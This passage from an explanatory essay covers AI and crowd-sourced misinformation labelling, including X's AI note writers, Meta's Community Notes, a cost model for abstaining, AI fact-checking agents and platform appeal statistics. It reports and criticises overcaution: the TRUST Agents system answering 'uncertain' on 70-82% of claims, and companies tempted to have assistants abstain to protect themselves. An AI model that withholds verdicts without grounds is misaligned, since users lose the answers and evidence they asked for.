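The writer of a Community Note has what courts call the burden of persuasion and must convince raters from both sides. If the writer fails, the post stays as it was. Community Notes therefore protects speakers in much the same way as a rule that labellers must prove falsity, although nobody has to rule on the evidence.

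### AI note writers

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes. Human contributors still decide which ones appear, so in theory an AI writer can be unreliable without misleading the public. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work for X, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on its 50 latest notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of harassment or abuse, and enough of them must resemble notes that people have found helpful. None of these checks tests whether the notes are true. After that, the number of notes a writer may publish each day depends on how raters judged its earlier ones. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number they approved and divides by the total, leaving out notes that very few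 people rated. A writer that scores 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500.

An early mistake showed that a note can do harm even if raters never approve it. In October 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on an MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, wrongly saying that the new video dated from 2017. The voting procedure worked as designed, in that only some users could see the draft and X never showed it to the public. But screenshots spread, and readers treated the proposal as a verdict. Senator Ted Cruz relied on the screenshots for a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI writer eventually corrected itself and attached a screenshot of its wrong note, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

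Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, one model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second model decided whether to write a note. The second model declined 29.0% of the posts because they did not seem misleading and another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

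X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the comparison was unfair to the AI. An AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Across the whole test, the typical AI note got 22 ratings and the typical human note got 51. The algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

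Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed individual ratings, allowing for each rater's viewpoint and habits. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. They then recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, and there was no statistically significant difference in how many would have appeared.

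The test therefore shows that a well-built AI writer can match human volunteers and perhaps slightly outdo them. People who rated both kinds of note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time. The AI's advantage seems to have come from its sources and tone. Its notes cited Reuters far more often and other posts on X far less often than human notes did, and raters called them argumentative less often. But when raters had reservations about a note, they were more likely to say it was not needed if the AI had written it, often because it corrected a joke or an opinion.

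By June 2026 AI was writing most of the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues report that X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes that month and 52% of those that raters approved, while using only 22% of the ratings. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. People and AI together produced 86% more approved notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

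Among posts with an approved note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% only by people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. If so, people might have covered some of those posts themselves if the AI had not written one first, but the growth in the total suggests that much of the coverage is new.

The Community Writer spares volunteer raters a lot of wasted effort by predicting what they will approve. One model estimates whether a post is likely to end up with an approved note, and it selects only 17% of posts in the largest feed of flagged posts for note writing. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and another can delete a note after just three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. But a post on which the two sides will never agree is unlikely to get an approved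 note, no matter how false it is, so the AI will tend to avoid the disputes that the voting procedure already handles badly.

### Notes that people and AI revise together

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an experienced note writer flags a post, X's language model Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok may then publish a revised version for them to rate again. The note's status becomes final after two weeks without a change.

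De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May, on 10,600 posts. People's suggestions helped, as final versions scored higher than first drafts. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful, and the next version's score rose by about 0.085 more when Grok adopted one. This is a good reason to let people challenge a verdict before it is published. But nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing checkable, and notes improved less after suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints.

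Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The main reason seems to be a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for approving an ordinary note at ten. Most people who rated a first version never rated the second. The posts may also have been harder, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

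In De and colleagues' comparison, X approved a larger share of AI notes than of human notes, but it approved a smaller share of Li and Bakker's AI notes than of the human notes on the same posts. These approval rates don't measure accuracy, and they are compatible because the notes were selected differently. De and colleagues counted notes across all of X, where AI writers pick posts on which a note is likely to succeed and people write about whatever they like. In Li and Bakker's study, the AI and human notes covered the same posts, but the human notes usually had a head start.

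### Agreement and truth

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. They may find a true note unhelpful because it corrects a joke, or a false one helpful because they share its mistake. Defenders reply that opponents rarely share the same bias, so it is hard for a note to satisfy both sides.

Evidence suggests that the notes X shows are mostly accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues found in 2024 that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate (cited in Miller and colleagues). But the study covered only one subject, which had good official sources to link to, and it was done before X admitted AI writers. The figure may not hold for AI notes about wars or elections. In the MIT test, raters who had reservations about a note called it incorrect about as often when AI had written it (24.0%) as when a person had (22.6%).

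The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw the note in 74% of those cases. In the worked example, if every left-leaning rater approves a note, at least 60% of right-leaning raters must also approve it for it to appear. A side that dislikes a true correction can therefore block it without offering evidence against it.

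A small organised group may be able to do the same. Research that the Board cites found that if 5% to 20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress notes they target. The Columbia Journalism Review found a Telegram channel that asked its followers to rate an accurate note on one of its own posts "not helpful", but the note won approval anyway.

Opposed groups can also agree on something false. The Board warned that two large groups with different politics may share a prejudice against a minority, and the algorithm would count their agreement as a sign of quality. South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of this in India, where people divide by religion, caste and language as well as by party. A formula that models disagreement along a single dimension can't represent all of these divisions. Experts told the Board that a more complex version was technically possible.

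Community Notes therefore seems to mislabel few posts but miss many falsehoods. That may be acceptable for a context note, since a failed note doesn't affect the speaker. The missed falsehoods become dangerous if people take the absence of a note as a finding that a post is true, as an AI assistant would if it treated unlabelled posts as reliable.

The procedure also depends on someone else weighing the evidence first. Professional fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes cite most often. Raters can agree that a fact-check is convincing, but someone must first do the checking, for example by phoning a hospital or finding the original video.

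### Delay and coverage

Agreement between opposed raters takes time. One study cited in the Oversight Board's advice found that X showed only 8.3% of the notes people proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Another analysis found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. If views of a post halve every six hours, as in the earlier example, about 95% of its readers have already seen it after 26 hours.

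AI writers can shorten the wait only partly. X lets AI writers with a good record see posts that few users have flagged, and the median post in that feed is about three hours old, compared with about ten hours in the feed of the most heavily flagged posts. On the same assumption about views, roughly 30% of a post's readers have already seen it after three hours, and 69% after ten. An AI system can draft a note within minutes of seeing a post, but it then has to wait for volunteers to rate the note. More than half of the notes without a result in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings.

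The delay matters most in a crisis. At the height of the riots that followed the 2024 Southport stabbings in Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times, and only one of those posts received a note. Other research the Board received found that about half of published notes were on "soft news" such as lifestyle and culture, while well-sourced notes on political events often stayed hidden.

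Some of this is deliberate, because a high threshold keeps out weak or partisan notes. But the threshold does not depend on how dangerous a claim is. A note on a false rumour during a riot needs the same agreement as a note on a misattributed film quotation, although leaving the rumour uncorrected does far more harm.

### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce a version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based on X's public algorithm. Contributors would take over from fact-checkers, and their notes would not reduce a post's reach as a fact-checker's "False" rating does. Contributors can also add notes to opinions and to politicians' posts, which Meta had exempted from fact-checking. Someone who objects to a note on their post can request a review by other contributors,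 but the note stays up in the meantime. Meta told the Board that it would not allow AI systems to submit notes, though people may use AI to help write them.

Meta reports rapid growth in Community Notes. In September 2025, about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published roughly 6%. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). That is one note for every 28 contributors. Meta also said more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026, but Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that such numbers are weak evidence of whether the notes work.

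The better test is which falsehoods get notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with a comparable figure of 20.5% for X. Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers used to label, and that its programme is newer than X's. Both sides may be right, because notes can cover more posts in total while missing most of the claims that professional fact-checkers consider worth investigating.

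Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. X publishes its notes, ratings and code, and the MIT test depended on them. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) criticized Meta for publishing neither its algorithm nor its ratings data. Meta says it plans to release data comparable to X's, but it gave the Board only some general figures, in confidence. A labeller who relies on a procedure instead of evidence should at least let people inspect the procedure.

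Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out if it extended the notes beyond the United States. In March 2026, the Board advised Meta not to introduce them in countries in a crisis or a long conflict. It said Meta should also leave out repressive states until it could show that contributors' identities were safe, and should at first leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. It advised caution around elections, and in places with several overlapping social divisions or with languages that Meta could not support. The Board gave more weight to harm that notes might cause than to harm they might fail to prevent. It did not judge how well the notes had worked in the United States.

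The Board also asked Meta to report every six months on how it was applying these criteria. In its *Community Notes PAO*, a response updated in June, Meta said it would implement the recommendation "in part" and intended to keep the Board informed. In September it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. Meta says it will not publish notes there, or move away from fact-checkers, until it is confident the system works.

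The next day the Oversight Board (2026) said that it had not yet received the first report and that some of its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of these countries. It urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. If Meta ends its contracts with fact-checkers in Latin America, contributors there may have fewer fact-checks to cite.

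## The case for showing the evidence and withholding a verdict

A health agency and a group of opposed raters both have to decide whether to correct a claim. People who take the fifth position think an AI system can often avoid that choice by reporting the evidence, stating how confident it is and leaving an open question open. In February 2020, WHO answered "No" to a question about nasal rinsing. An assistant could instead have described the small trials on colds and added that nobody had tested rinsing against the new virus.

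A burden of proof matters most when one side has to lose, as in Brian Schaffer's case. A labeller can report that the evidence is balanced, in which case neither side loses by default.

Defenders also argue, as Jeffrey did when writing about scientists, that people need different amounts of proof. A patient choosing a treatment needs more certainty than someone settling a bet, so one verdict cannot suit both.

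An assistant that gives no verdict still selects which studies to mention and how much space to give each. If it describes three small favourable trials and omits a large unfavourable one, most readers will conclude that the treatment works. Withholding a verdict lightens the assistant's burden of proof, but it must still be able to defend its selection.

### When "unresolved" is the cheapest answer

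The earlier cost formula compared a "false" label with doing nothing. Abstention adds a third option, which has a cost of its own. Call that cost *d*. It includes the time of readers who wanted an answer, the doubt that "unresolved" casts on a true claim, and the belief in a false claim that a firm label would have prevented. As before, *p* is the probability that the claim is false, *W* the cost of a wrong label and *M* the cost of a missed falsehood. The expected costs are:

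- "False" label: (1 − *p*)*W*
- No warning: *pM*
- "Unresolved": *d*

A "false" label costs no more than abstaining when (1 − *p*)*W* ≤ *d*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ 1 − *d*/*W*

Giving no warning costs no more than abstaining when *pM* ≤ *d*, or

*p* ≤ *d*/*M*

Between these two thresholds, abstaining has the lowest expected loss. The engineer C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject illegible ones.

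Suppose that *W* is 10, *M* is 2 and *d* is 0.5. The labeller should then write "false" if the probability that the claim is false is 0.95 or more, give no warning if it is 0.25 or less, and call the claim unresolved in between.

| Probability that the claim is false | Cost of "false" label | Cost of no warning | Cost of "unresolved" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.20 | 0.5 | No warning |
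| 0.40 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Unresolved |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.76 | 0.5 | Unresolved |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 1.94 | 0.5 | "False" label |

Allowing abstention changes the label for the claim at 0.88. With only two options, the threshold would be 10 ÷ (10 + 2), or about 0.83, so the labeller would call the claim false, with a 12% risk of being wrong. Labelling it "unresolved" carries less than half the expected loss of calling it false.

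Letting the labeller abstain also helps with the odd result that an emergency could justify calling a probably true claim "false". If a missed falsehood becomes ten times as harmful, *M* rises to 20 and the labeller should warn readers about any claim with more than a 2.5% chance of being false. The threshold for the word "false" stays at 0.95, because it depends only on *d* and *W*. In practice *d* would probably rise too, since "unresolved" protects readers less than a firm label. If *d* tripled to 1.5, the threshold for "false" would fall to 0.85, still well above one half.

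If *d* is large enough, the middle range disappears. With these values of *W* and *M*, that happens at about 1.67, where both thresholds meet at 0.83 and the labeller is back to two options. A very small *d*, which treats abstention as almost harmless, widens the middle range. At 0.05, the labeller would need 99.5% certainty to write "false" and would call almost everything unresolved.

The thresholds also require good calibration. If a system is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, each "false" label at that level has an expected loss of 1.5, three times the loss from abstaining.

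### Coverage and accuracy on answered claims

Researchers describe a system that may abstain by its coverage, the share of claims on which it gives a verdict, and its selective accuracy, the share of those verdicts that are right. Each figure is misleading without the other. For example, a system that gave a verdict on only the easiest claim in a thousand could have perfect selective accuracy.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checking agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent could search the web, search academic papers and run code, for up to eight rounds. It then returned "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain", with a confidence score and the kind of source it had relied on. The model itself judged whether the evidence was good enough for a verdict, without a formula or fixed threshold, so a speaker would have no published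 rule explaining why it called one claim "refuted" and another "uncertain".

Yang gave the agent 95 claims, of which 57 were true and 38 false. It answered 89 of them (93.7%) and was right on 97.8% of those. A simpler system that used the same model with web search, but had to answer every claim, was right on 97.9% of all 95, which weakens the argument for abstention.

In whole numbers, the agent got 87 claims right and two wrong, and abstained on six. The simpler system got 93 right and two wrong. Abstaining therefore did not reduce the number of errors, and the simpler system must have been right on at least four of the six claims the agent did not judge. Under the penalties in the table, the agent's six abstentions would have added 3 units of penalty with no benefit.

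The simpler system also did better on three measures of how well confidence matched accuracy. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.0213, compared with 0.0385 for the agent (lower is better). Much of this difference comes from how Yang scored abstentions. Each "uncertain" counted as a probability of 0.5, so the agent's six abstentions added about 0.016 to its score. The other two measures counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer.

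A larger limitation is that every claim in the test had a known answer. "Uncertain" could never be right, so the test could not show whether the agent recognises an open question, which defenders of abstention most need to know. The test was also small. With 89 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the agent's selective accuracy runs from about 92% to 99%.

*TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that abstains far too often. The paper tests it on short political statements from the LIAR dataset, whose labels come from PolitiFact. The basic version compared each claim with passages from a limited collection, mainly Wikipedia and selected news and government documents, and answered "uncertain" about 70% of the time. A more elaborate version split each claim into parts and put each part to a "jury" of four AI verifiers with different instructions, including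 one instructed to be cautious when the evidence was weak. This version abstained on about 82% of claims.

The remaining verdicts do not seem to have been reliable enough to justify so much caution. The basic version gave the right verdict on about 19% of all statements, which implies that it was right on fewer than two-thirds of those it answered. An older language model that the researchers had trained on the dataset answered every statement and was right on 65%.

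Gaddam and colleagues mainly blame the search for evidence, though they also mention the small models they used. They regard abstention as often correct when evidence is weak. That is reasonable, but the evidence was weak mostly because the collection was small. Many of the statements concerned American political events that PolitiFact had already researched, so "uncertain" was accurate only about the evidence available to the system.

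### Fact-checkers' middle categories

Human fact-checkers have long used ratings between "true" and "false" for different purposes. The website Snopes uses "Unproven" for claims that have little or no evidence in their favour but that nobody can definitively disprove. This rating and Voice of San Diego's similar "Unfounded" are both verdicts on the available evidence.

Researchers who build tests for fact-checking software often include the label "not enough evidence". AVeriTeC, a 2023 collection of 4,568 real claims, has that label and a separate one for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The two labels roughly match unsupported and contested claims. In *More Than Just Warnings* (2025), Tang, Rohles and colleagues complain that labels on social media often mark claims with conflicting evidence as false. In their experiment with 537 people, more finely graded ratings led to more nuanced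 opinions.

"Missing context" is a criticism of the post, although it looks like another middle category. A labeller who uses it asserts that the speaker left out something important and that readers will probably get the wrong idea as a result. Both assertions need support. When Lead Stories put this label on the British Medical Journal's article about Pfizer's vaccine trial, it was criticizing the article, not reporting that the evidence was unresolved.

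A platform that calls a claim "unproven" and then hides it has still, in effect, judged the claim. Before restricting a post, it should meet the standard of proof for a restriction.

### Written rules for AI assistants

Several AI developers now publish rules on how their assistants should treat disputed claims. These rules often imply a burden of proof, though none of them uses the term.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI tells them to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several significant views, the models should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. They should avoid "false neutrality" when there is no valid opposing view. They may explain that a theory has no supporting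 evidence, but they should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user.

OpenAI also wants a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more careful when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranks outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

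The ranking alone does not determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. Suppose the five outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, a confident answer is worth 4*q* on average, a hedged answer 1 + 2*q*, and no answer 2. The confident answer is best when *q* is above one half, and no answer is best when it is below, so hedging is never better than both alternatives. If a confident wrong answer is worth −10 instead of 0, the ranking is unchanged, but hedging is best when *q* is between 0.5 and about 0.92.

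Another of OpenAI's rules fits poorly with the fifth position. Under this rule, models should express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages, unless a user or developer asks for figures. This makes conversation more natural, but "it might be" could mean 30% or 70%, and neither the user nor an outside researcher can easily check whether the phrase was well calibrated.

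OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a clarification of how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Naming unsupported premises separately from false ones is an improvement, because users need a different correction for each.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. On contested political questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself. But it confines this reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not like it. The document also says that seeking the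 truth can mean disagreeing with experts, so its approach differs from automatic deference to official bodies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both come closest to the fifth position, which calls for a firm verdict when the evidence supports one. OpenAI also borrows from the third by advising more care when the stakes are high. Anthropic is more explicit about when an assistant may withhold a verdict, because it ties this to why people disagree.

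xAI, which became SpaceXAI in July 2026, takes a different approach with its assistant, Grok. It publishes many of Grok's system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins. The best-documented changes date from July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an instruction that, on controversial questions, Grok should search for sources representing all parties and "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased." According to Fortune (2025), Grok was also not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views as long as they were substantiated. After users noticed Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, xAI added that its answers must come from "independent analysis", as Willison (2025) reported.

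The requirement that Grok substantiate its assertions is closest to the second position, because it would also apply when Grok calls a claim false. The instruction to search for sources on all sides fits the fifth. The rule about the media is a presumption against one group of sources, and it could make a well-documented claim look less certain than it is. The instructions reject the fourth position's reliance on established authorities.

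A system prompt is also easy to change. The Decoder reports that on 8 July 2025 Grok told users there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, after new instructions but no important discovery on the subject, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were scientifically only two. xAI changed the instructions again on 15 July, so that month's wording may not apply to the Grok models of late 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, uses its constitution at various stages of training, which makes sudden reversals less likely but mistakes slower to correct.

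In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set two principles for the language models US federal agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts.

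The truth-seeking rule is closest to the fifth position, since it requires a model to admit uncertainty and does not tell it to defer to any authority. Unlike the developers' own documents, it can carry a financial penalty, because a vendor that breaks the contract and does not fix the problem may have to pay for removing its system. But the agency that bought the model judges whether the vendor has complied. If a question is about that agency's conduct, an official body again has a say in whether criticism of itself counts as true.

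Written rules show what developers intend, but models do not always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target. OpenAI reports that overall compliance in its own tests was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' written statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between companies. These figures cover everything from tone to safety, so a model could score well overall and still handle uncertainty badly.

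### False balance and evasion

Critics say that an assistant that shows "both sides" will make settled questions look open. A user who asks whether antibiotics kill the coronavirus should be told that they do not, because a survey of opinions would mislead them. The cost formula supports the critics here. With the figures in the table, if a claim is 99.9% likely to be false, a "false" label costs 0.01 units and an "unresolved" label costs fifty times as much.

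The harder case is when somebody works to keep a question open. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", meaning that the industry could compete with the evidence on smoking by making it seem disputed. An assistant that counted studies or quoted one expert from each side would be easy to exploit. It can avoid this by asking how much each piece of evidence should change the probability that a claim is true. Ten studies designed to find no link would have come out the same whether or not smoking causes cancer, so together they should hardly change that probability.

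Another complaint is that companies will abstain to protect themselves. Few people sue or campaign against an AI system for telling them a matter is complicated, so abstaining spares the company the consequences of a wrong verdict, even though users bear most of the harm from an unhelpful answer. The company will therefore be tempted to set *d*, the harm of abstaining, too low in the formula. If *d* should be 0.5 but the company counts only its own share of 0.05, it will call a claim unresolved when the claim is 97% likely to be false and users would be better off with "false".

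Political neutrality is an especially tempting goal. Fortune's *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’* (2025) reported the result of one company's test. Such a test can show whether a model treats left and right alike, but a model could do so by being too vague with both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns models of this danger, saying that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is "itself a form of agenda". A better check would mix politically sensitive claims with dull ones that have equally strong evidence. If the assistant hedges more on the sensitive claims, something other than the evidence is making it cautious.

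Before the Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish Scotland's "not proven" verdict, critics said that it left victims without a clear answer and left the people acquitted under suspicion. An "unresolved" label on a true claim can likewise leave the speaker under suspicion. But unlike a criminal court, which needs a final result, a labeller can return to the claim when there is more evidence.

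### Who does the remaining work

Yang acknowledges that abstention can shift work to human reviewers. Suppose a platform checks a million claims a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one the AI system leaves open. At the abstention rate in Yang's test, reviewers would have about 63,000 claims and 10,500 hours of work every day. At the 70% rate of the *TRUST Agents* system, they would have 700,000 claims and nearly 117,000 hours. If the platform has no reviewers, either readers check these claims themselves or nobody does.

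Readers are often badly placed to weigh the evidence themselves. Most people scrolling through a feed will not compare three clinical trials, and even a reader who tries may not know that a trial without a placebo is weak evidence. Showing the evidence therefore has to include interpreting it, not just listing links. For the salt-water claim, a useful note would be "Small trials suggest that rinsing may shorten colds. Nobody has tested whether it prevents COVID-19."

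An assistant can also give firm advice while a claim remains unresolved. It could tell the user that rinsing with sterile or boiled water is cheap and carries little risk, but should not replace proven precautions. Giving such advice in a note beneath a public post is much harder, because the writer does not know what each reader is trying to decide.

### Abstention needs grounds too

The best reply to all these objections is that "unresolved" is a claim about the evidence, and the labeller should be able to support it. A labeller who calls a question contested should be able to point to competent people who disagree, or to sound studies with conflicting results. A labeller who says there is too little evidence should be able to describe a search that would probably have found more if it existed.

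An assistant that withholds a verdict should say why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* distinguishes several sources of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, and inherently unanswerable questions. The assistant's wording should reflect which one applies. If it has merely failed to find an answer, it can say "I could not find any reports about this company," but it should not say "Scientists disagree about this," because that is a claim about the state of a field.

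Abstention is also premature when one more check would probably settle the matter. In the earlier example, the claim that parliament had passed a tax bill was about 91% likely to be false after a news search found nothing. With a threshold of 95%, the labeller should not yet write "false". But parliament also publishes a record of the bills it passes, which takes a few seconds to search. If that search is as reliable as the news search, and independent of it, a second empty result raises the probability to about 99%, which is enough to label the claim "false" instead of "unresolved".

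## How often verdicts are reversed on appeal, and what that shows

Whether labellers should have to prove their verdicts depends partly on how often they mark true or unsettled claims "false". If they often do, there is a good case for requiring proof, but if they hardly ever do, a heavy burden of proof would protect few speakers and leave more falsehoods unlabelled. Platforms and appeal bodies publish reversal rates, the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer overturns, but these are probably a poor measure of how common wrong labels are. For recent decisions involving misinformation, the platforms' own rates range from 9% to 94%, and their accuracy is unlikely to vary that much.

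### What platforms report

The largest count comes from Meta, which removed 27 million items from Facebook and Instagram between March 2020 and July 2022 under its list of false COVID-19 claims. It restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, or 4.8% of removals. The share of appeals that succeeded can't be calculated from the Oversight Board's account, which gives no figure for how many people appealed. Users could click to disagree with a removal, but Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity, so some people with good cases may never have had an answer.

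In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, EU users appealed to the platforms against 165 million moderation decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% is a share of appealed decisions, not of all decisions, and it covers every subject that platforms moderate, so it can't be compared directly with Meta's 4.8%.

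More specific figures come from reports under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Large platforms that sign the code report every six months and, since July 2025, have faced a yearly independent audit, according to the European Commission. TikTok's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025 lists 218,163 videos that the company removed in the EU under its misinformation policy. Users appealed 62,111 times, and TikTok reversed its decision in 45,307 cases, or 72.9% of appeals. It therefore restored about 21% of the videos it had removed, though this figure is inexact because users have 180 days to appeal and some of these appeals must concern earlier removals.

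TikTok's fact-checking partners reviewed 13,072 videos in the EU, and their assessments led to 1,589 of those removals, or 0.7% of the total. For the rest, TikTok relied on its guidelines and on "known misinformation trends". Many of the reversals may therefore concern videos that TikTok wrongly matched to a known falsehood, such as videos mocking it. That is a different mistake from calling a true claim false.

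Meta reports that Facebook demoted more than 7.2 million posts as likely misinformation in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) over the same six months. Users appealed against fewer than 2% of these demotions and won about a tenth of their appeals. Users who appealed against removals won far more often, about 94% of the time on Instagram. But Meta's removal figures combine harmful health misinformation with inauthentic behaviour and interference with voting or a census, so they don't show how many of these cases depended on whether a claim was true. The appeal tables also don't separately list fact-checkers' labels, which are the closest thing on Facebook to a plain verdict of "false".

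| Decisions | Number | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 removals by Meta, worldwide, March 2020 to July 2022 (Oversight Board) | 27 million | Not given | 1.3 million | Unknown | 4.8% |
| Misinformation removals in the EU, July to December 2025 (TikTok) | 218,163 | 62,111 | 45,307 | 72.9% | 21% |
| Facebook demotions, same months (Meta) | Over 7.2 million | Over 120,000 | 11,823 | About 10% | 0.2% |
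| Instagram demotions, same months (Meta) | Over 38,000 | Over 2,900 | 275 | About 9% | 0.7% |
| Facebook removals, mixed policies (Meta) | Over 3.4 million | Over 3,000 | 2,081 | About 69% | 0.06% |
| Instagram removals, mixed policies (Meta) | Over 160,000 | Over 9,300 | 8,744 | About 94% | 5% |
| All subjects, all platforms, EU, first two years of the Act (European Commission) | Not given | 165 million | Nearly 50 million | 30% | Unknown |

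People can quote 69% to argue that Facebook is careless or 0.06% to argue that it is careful, although both figures describe the same removals.

Delay may explain part of the low appeal rate for demotions, because many people may reasonably not bother to appeal if they face a long wait. In most countries, Meta took a median of a few minutes to decide appeals against Facebook removals, but more than five days to decide appeals against demotions. The median for demotions was 28 days in Germany and 65 days in Italy.

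### What outside reviewers decided

A platform that reviews its own decisions may uphold too many of them or reverse too many. Independent bodies should be a better check, but their figures require even more careful interpretation.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 10,200 decisions. Of these, 7,378 were default rulings, which are evidence of poor cooperation by platforms but don't measure the accuracy of the platforms' decisions. The Centre's staff reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

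In about 1,350 of the 1,714 reversals, the Centre thought the platform should have removed a post it had left up. The 59% figure therefore doesn't show that platforms take down too much.

The Centre overturned platforms' decisions on misinformation less often than average. It reviewed 310 complaints about alleged misinformation that a platform had left online and overturned the platform in 96 of them (31%), compared with 70% for hate speech. Each of the 96 may be a falsehood the platform missed, but none is a case of a platform wrongly labelling a claim false.

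Only disputes over removals bear on wrong labels, and the Centre reviewed just 12 of these about misinformation. Its chart gives the result as "12 (100%)", which could mean that it upheld all 12 removals or overturned them all. It must have upheld them, because it says elsewhere that the removals it overturned most often were those of restricted goods, at 65%. This is a good result for the platforms, but the sample is very small. If platforms were wrong in one misinformation removal out of five, 12 decisions in a row would still favour them about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

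The 12 were not a representative sample either. TikTok's internal reviewers had probably corrected many of the clearest mistakes before anyone went to the Centre. Platforms also failed to supply the content in about two-thirds of all disputes over removed posts, so their cooperation partly determined which removals were reviewed.

Default rulings can distort an overall reversal rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* states that, in its first months, the Centre overturned platforms' decisions in 77% of 1,565 rulings. About two-thirds of those reversals were defaults, made without a review. Among the rulings that followed a review, the reversal rate was about 52%.

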